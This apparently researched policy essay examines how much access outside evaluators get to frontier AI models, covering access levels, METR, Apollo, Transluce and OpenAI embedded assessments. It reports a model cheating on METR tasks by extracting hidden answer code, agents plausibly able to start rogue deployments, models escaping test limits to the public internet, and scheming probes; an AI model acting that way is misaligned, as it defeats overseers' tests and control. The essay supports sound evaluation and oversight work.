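Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists what a model evaluation team should receive, including "access to model activations, gradients, logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)". Logits are the token scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The list also includes the model's written reasoning, relevant training data, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but it does not include weights.

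Appendix 3.4 applies to evaluation teams in general, both in-house and outside. In Appendix 3.5, developers commit to giving independent external evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources (pursuant to Appendix 3.4)".

The list applies only "as appropriate", so an outside evaluator isn't entitled to activations in every test. Developers must also take the security risks of deeper access into account. A developer might reasonably decide that a test of chemistry knowledge needs only the model's answers, while a test for hidden deception needs activations. The Code doesn't guarantee outsiders the same access as employees, and developers can run background checks on evaluators who might be able to obtain unreleased weights.

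Developers can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when they have searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The second is when the new model is about as safe as an earlier reference model, or safer. To qualify, it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. This second exemption would still apply if the model's behaviour had changed in a way the developer hadn't noticed, though an outside evaluator with access to activations might find such a change.

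The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. It also bars developers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's prompts and outputs without permission. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that both sides need such protection, because evaluators have to keep their test questions secret just as developers have to protect their models. Evaluators have more to protect when they use internal signals, because if they run a probe on the developer's servers, the developer could learn both the test prompts and what the probe is meant to detect.

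### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to make "appropriate" access more concrete by defining three levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) lets evaluators query the model and read its written reasoning, and do the same with versions from earlier in training and versions without safety training. AL2 adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over token sampling, and the responses of the developer's safety classifiers. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with a loss function the evaluator chooses.

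The table shows the lowest level at which an evaluator could obtain each signal.

| Signal | What it requires | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a text monitor | Prompts and outputs | AL1 |
| Log-odds of "yes" over "no" | Log-probabilities | AL2 |
| Score from the developer's own probe | Classifier responses | AL2, if the developer counts the probe as a safety classifier |
| Score from the evaluator's own probe | Activations | AL3 |
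| Gradient signature or gradient attribution | Gradients | AL3 |
| Influence estimate | Gradients and training examples | AL3, if the evaluator can query the training data |

Charnock and colleagues class a limited view of activations as grey-box access, but they don't include activations in their list for AL2. An evaluator at that level could therefore at most test a probe the developer had already built. Even AL3 access may not be enough to estimate influence. The list for that level includes a detailed breakdown of the datasets, which describes the data but doesn't supply examples to rank. Elsewhere they mention controlled queries of the datasets, which might supply those examples.

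Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation. They match these levels to the Code's standards of best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods. They read AL1 as the minimum the Code requires, which would let a developer comply without giving outsiders any internal signals, but they acknowledge that other readings are possible.

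A weakness of tying the minimum to companies' current best practice is that withholding activations remains acceptable as long as no company gives them to outsiders. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, but that AL2 was "clearly within reach" for leading companies. If several developers started providing activations, the minimum would rise for all developers.

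### Evaluations shortly before release

Outside evaluators have often had much less time than the Code's 20 business days. They got a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A week is enough to run existing benchmarks and try known jailbreaks, but rarely enough to design a new test or repeat one that failed. It would also be tight for building and checking a probe.

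METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided API access to the final model, the model's raw written reasoning, and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received includes no activations, gradients, weights or training data. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the summary METR published.

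METR wanted to measure the length of software tasks the model could complete, but the model often cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The measurement depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts, and access to the model's raw reasoning did not remove this uncertainty.

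An evaluation can also fall short for reasons unrelated to model internals. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not properly test whether OpenAI's final safeguards worked before GPT-5.5 was released. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for cyberattacks. To check this claim, AISI needed to attack the final system, which doesn't require access to activations.

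Government testers have sometimes received more. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have shared details of their safeguards, including architecture, known weaknesses and classifier scores, with AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The scores help an evaluator find inputs that a monitor misses, but they don't let the evaluator look for something the developer's classifier wasn't trained to detect.

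### METR's assessment of four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

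METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the organisation's access as unprecedented. However, the risk report's executive summary doesn't mention activations, gradients, weights or training data, so it's unclear from the summary whether any of the companies provided them.

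The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They could still redact non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether others did.

METR acknowledges it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Deeper access would not fix this problem, and might make it worse if evaluators had more to lose by offending a developer.

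### Pledges of employee-like access

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which they presented as the first step towards controlling the pace of frontier AI development. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to give these embedded evaluators employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes commitments to employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

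If a company promises outside evaluators "employee-level" access without specifying which employees' access they will match, it is unclear which internal signals they can compute. An interpretability researcher may work with activations and gradients every day, while someone who reviews safety reports may never see either.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper that shares several authors with the proposal for three access levels, recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as the developer's internal risk-assessment team or the team responsible for the system under test. Evaluators could then attack the developer's safety systems directly, question staff, and read incident logs, agent transcripts and internal policies. Under this standard, an evaluator testing a probe should get the activations that the probe's own developers use.

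GovAI recommends that assessments start with three areas: monitoring of internal AI agents, the permissions and security controls that restrict them, and the alignment of the models. Assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators could then check a monitor again after a model update, which a single review before release doesn't allow.

### OpenAI's first four agreements

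OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these can include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, but an evaluator with access to a checkpoint may not have access to the weights themselves. A developer might only let the evaluator send prompts to the checkpoint, or might let the evaluator run code that reads activations and computes gradients. The published descriptions leave much of this unclear. In the table, "not listed" means that the description of an arrangement doesn't mention the item, though OpenAI may still provide it.

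| Evaluator | Subject | Activations | Gradients | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Relevant data included |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Probably, as part of "model internals" | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not listed | Not listed | Samples from checkpoints, not necessarily weights | Rollouts from the run included |
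| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Transcripts from earlier training runs included |

Goodfire's arrangement is the only one explicitly about model internals, which its interpretability researchers will analyse with the company's own software. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's research team, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It could make OpenAI's training safer without giving the public an independent assessment of that training.

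Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will test four claims that Apollo set out earlier in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). The claims are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that the model has not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim needs different evidence. Training records and influence estimates are relevant to the first, and activations could help with the last if a model stopped writing such reasoning down.

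METR will be able to set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI's description mentions only sampling from the checkpoints, which would be enough to find a bad behaviour and see when in training it appeared. If METR also had gradients and the rollouts from the run, it could also try to trace the behaviour back to particular rollouts. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.

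Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, its staff will have six weeks of access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and they can use some of their own tools. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the compute. OpenAI also has to approve the staff who take part.

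These agreements give outside evaluators clearly more time and information than Charnock and colleagues described in January. They had found no company that gave evaluators more than 20 business days, while Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months. They had also found no company that disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, and Apollo is now due to receive relevant data directly. It is much less clear whether evaluators can compute their own probe scores or gradients.

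### Does the first phase meet OpenAI's pledge?

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and calls the four organisations good choices, but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, and Mowshowitz worries that the company is retreating from it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

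Transluce supports the main criticism, writing that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Its staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Employees also have to ask for permissions, but usually not on a six-week timetable with a fixed set of models.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and it makes sense to test security procedures on a small scale before giving outsiders broader access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, based on broader and deeper access, but the details are not final. The first phase meets part of the pledge. Independent evaluators will work inside the company, but at least one of them, Transluce, will not have the same access as an employee.

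### Apollo's case for deeper access

Apollo Research argues for white-box access because activations may reveal evaluation awareness when a model's written reasoning doesn't. Apollo also argues for embedded evaluators, whose access would go beyond one model's internals. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model comes too late for some risks. A model could cause harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Apollo says a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose much too early in development for a final test to catch. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Activations from the released model wouldn't show this, so Apollo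 asks for access equivalent to an employee's.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because in-house researchers know their own training runs better than any outsider could. Apollo Research agrees that developers have more context, but points out that detecting scheming takes skills that ordinary model development doesn't. An outside organisation can build those skills and use them at several companies. It can also review sensitive internals and publish only its conclusion, which would make a developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets.

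### What developers stand to lose

Apollo's plan to work for several developers also gives developers a reason to hesitate. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who visits competing companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A confidentiality agreement protects documents better than it protects what an evaluator has learned about which training methods work. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments address this risk with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but a long cooling-off period would make it harder for evaluators to pool their expertise.

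Evaluations can be dangerous. OpenAI reported that during cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners, its models went beyond the intended limits and reached the public internet. The models had reduced safeguards and were tested under specific conditions. These incidents are a strong reason to control the test environment, but not to withhold activations, because reading activations gives the model no new way to act. Even text-only access carries this risk if the evaluator connects a model with weak safeguards to tools.

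Embedding outside evaluators at the developer may help protect sensitive data and the model, since both can stay on the developer's systems. GovAI argues that embedded assessments can provide deeper access under stronger security controls.

Staff time is harder to save, because engineers have to set up accounts, explain internal software and review what the evaluators want to publish, often just before a release, when they are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison and adopting standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail. They also warn that a model may change during a 20-day evaluation, leaving the evaluators with results for a version that the company never releases. Continuous assessment would reduce this problem, because evaluators could rerun their tests on each new version, but it would take more of the developer's time overall.

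### Turning access into evidence

Embedded evaluators who use a probe to detect hidden deception need access to activations, transcripts with known deception, and enough time to test the probe on them. If an untested probe flags nothing, they can't tell whether the model is honest or the probe doesn't work. Apollo Research warns that even with adequate access, embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or developers give their findings little weight.

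Publication terms also limit what the public can learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Access to model internals would help here because Apollo could take its own measurements instead of relying on what employees say.

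Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its staff found deception in one of those models, the complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public report would have to omit them. Transluce has the right to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so if OpenAI refuses a request for activations or gradients, readers should be able to find out.
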